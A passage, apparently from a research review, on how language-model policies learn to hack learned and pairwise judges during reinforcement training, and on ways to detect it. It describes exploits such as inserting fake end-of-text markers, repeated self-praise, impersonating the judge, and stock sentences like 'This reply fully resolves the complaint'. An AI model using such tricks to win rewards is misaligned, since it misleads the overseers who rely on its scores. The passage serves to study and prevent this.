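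The reward model preferred long answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. Two further graders lowered the reward for specific tricks. One flagged padding, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise, and the other flagged replies that asked for clarification or refused without good reason. Reflection weighted each kind of flag by how often human labels confirmed it.

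For early checkpoints, people's overall preference depended most on whether an answer covered the whole request, but as the model improved, it depended more on whether the answer stayed focused. A judge calibrated only on early answers would have kept rewarding extra coverage, so Reflection collected new human labels every two weeks on answers from the latest checkpoints.

At the end of training, the separate judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with another model, GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. This is good evidence that long training on comparisons doesn't have to end in hacking. It doesn't show which correction mattered most, because Reflection changed the judges, anchors and penalties during training.

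### Bigger judges and more accurate judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using pairwise verdicts from judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used online direct preference optimization, not GRPO. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A 32-billion-parameter judge, which they call Gold, labeled the smaller judges' training data and later rated the policies.

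Training with larger judges generally produced better policies. When the judges answered without reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a highest Elo rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. The 231-point gap between the first and last ratings means winning about 79% of comparisons. Judge size helped less consistently when the judges reasoned before answering, and the 8-billion judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion one.

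A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. Reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often at every size, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In another experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. A fixed test set can't show how a judge will score the new kinds of answers that a policy learns to produce to score well with it.

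Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with gpt-oss-120b rating policies trained against reasoning judges much more highly. How the judges learned to reason may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs on the stronger judge's reasoning. When they skipped this step for their pointwise judges and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies hacked those judges too. For a 4-billion-parameter judge, skipping it lowered agreement with the stronger judge only from 85.9 to 85.1 on their scale, so the fixed test again gave little sign of the hacking.

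Judge size has a similar effect when the judge scores each answer separately. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school maths against different judges and measured the share of wrong answers each judge accepted late in training. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 99%, the 3-billion one 86% and the 7-billion one 47%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 76% and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89%, so size alone doesn't make a judge hard to fool.

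### Task, judge, anchor or stopping point

A stronger judge clearly helps, but judge strength can't explain why the Pref-GRPO and DeepMind experiments support opposite conclusions. The test with converted scores and the maths experiment each used one judge for both of their rewards. Neither experiment used a fixed anchor. Beam's first recipe used one and collapsed anyway, so an anchor alone doesn't prevent hacking.

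The difference in task is a more plausible explanation. A policy that writes text can address the judge directly, by impersonating it or declaring its own answer correct, while an image generator has fewer ways to persuade the judge. A judge may also detect a fault in an image more easily when a better image is beside it. Chang and colleagues saw no obvious hacking after training an image generator on pairwise comparisons for 600 steps, although their heavy penalty for moving away from the original model may have helped.

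The two experiments also tested different kinds of comparison. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates reduced the weight of extreme scores, but the judge never saw two images together. The DeepMind team changed both what the judge read and what it had to decide. It may therefore be true both that win rates limit the damage from extreme scores and that pairwise judging of text speeds up hacking.

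The stopping point alone can reverse a ranking. Raychev and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, one trained for the task and one used off the shelf. The policy trained with the first peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. The trained judge would therefore look better in a comparison at the peak but worse in one at the end. If comparison only makes learning faster, a policy trained on comparisons could look better early and worse later. A fair test would therefore also compare the policies at many points in training and at equal distances from the starting model.

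### Finding the problem when the win rate stays at one half

All-pairs win rates always average one half within a group, so the training reward can't reveal hacking. A win rate against a fixed opponent can rise or fall during training. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared their policies with GPT-4o during training. But if the training judge also decides those comparisons, a policy that has learned to fool it will appear to improve. Hacking shows up when the policy wins more often according to the training judge but not according to a judge that took no part in training.

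Playing checkpoints against each other can also show whether the policy is still changing. Kenton and colleagues did this with solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Early in training, solvers from later checkpoints won more often against the same critic, but this pattern faded after about 40% of training. Because the same judge decides who wins, the test can't distinguish better solutions from more persuasive ones.

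Outside judges can fail too, because models often share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model on win rates from a reasoning judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, nearly matching OpenAI's much more capable o3. The model had learned to insert fake end-of-text markers and repeated praise of its own answer, which raised its scores from both GPT-4.1 and the training judge.

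The same failure appears less obviously in the Pref-GRPO experiments. After training on HPSv2, the image generator scored higher than the original on four other preference models, including PickScore and ImageReward, even though its colors were oversaturated. Adding more judges of the same general kind would not have revealed the problem, but the generator's score on GenEval, an object-detection benchmark, fell from 62.9 to 59.3.

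Answers that a program can check give firmer evidence. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In their baseline, this correlation fell steadily while the reward rose. For a pairwise judge, a developer could collect pairs in which the current policy got one answer right and one wrong, and record how often the judge picks the right one. The pairs have to come from the current policy because a judge may stay accurate on old answers while failing on new ones.

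Measuring accuracy on new problems also matters. In one of Wang's runs, the judge accepted 57% of answers to held-out problems before training and 91% afterwards, while the share of right answers fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy during training was misleading. It rose early in 11 of 12 settings, but where Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy gave its most likely answer more often, not because that answer had improved. When Wang rewarded right answers directly as a control, using the same recipe, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that policy's lack of progress.

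Tasks such as customer replies have only a few checkable parts, so simple counts and human readers have to cover the rest. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the highly rated stories began with the same line. They also had a different judge compare policies trained with direct judges to policies trained with reasoning judges. It preferred the direct-judge policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to an even split to confirm the study's main result.

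A developer can also look for likely hacks before training starts. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy produced each exploit by how often the judge accepted it. The exploit with the highest product was the first to spread in all 12 of their main runs with hacking, while the acceptance rate alone identified it in only six. They had planted the exploits in the policy beforehand, because they were too rare otherwise. Reflection uses a similar rule for Beam. If a share p of answers show some behavior, and their rewards are g standard deviations higher than those of the other answers in the group, the log-odds of the behavior grow at a rate of

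2c · g · p(1 − p)

where c is a constant that Reflection fitted on one completed run. From a few dozen scored groups, this rule predicted whether training would spread or suppress particular kinds of misbehavior. Applied to the late-parcel judge, it would mean measuring how often replies already end with "This reply fully resolves the complaint" and how much that sentence raises their win rate.
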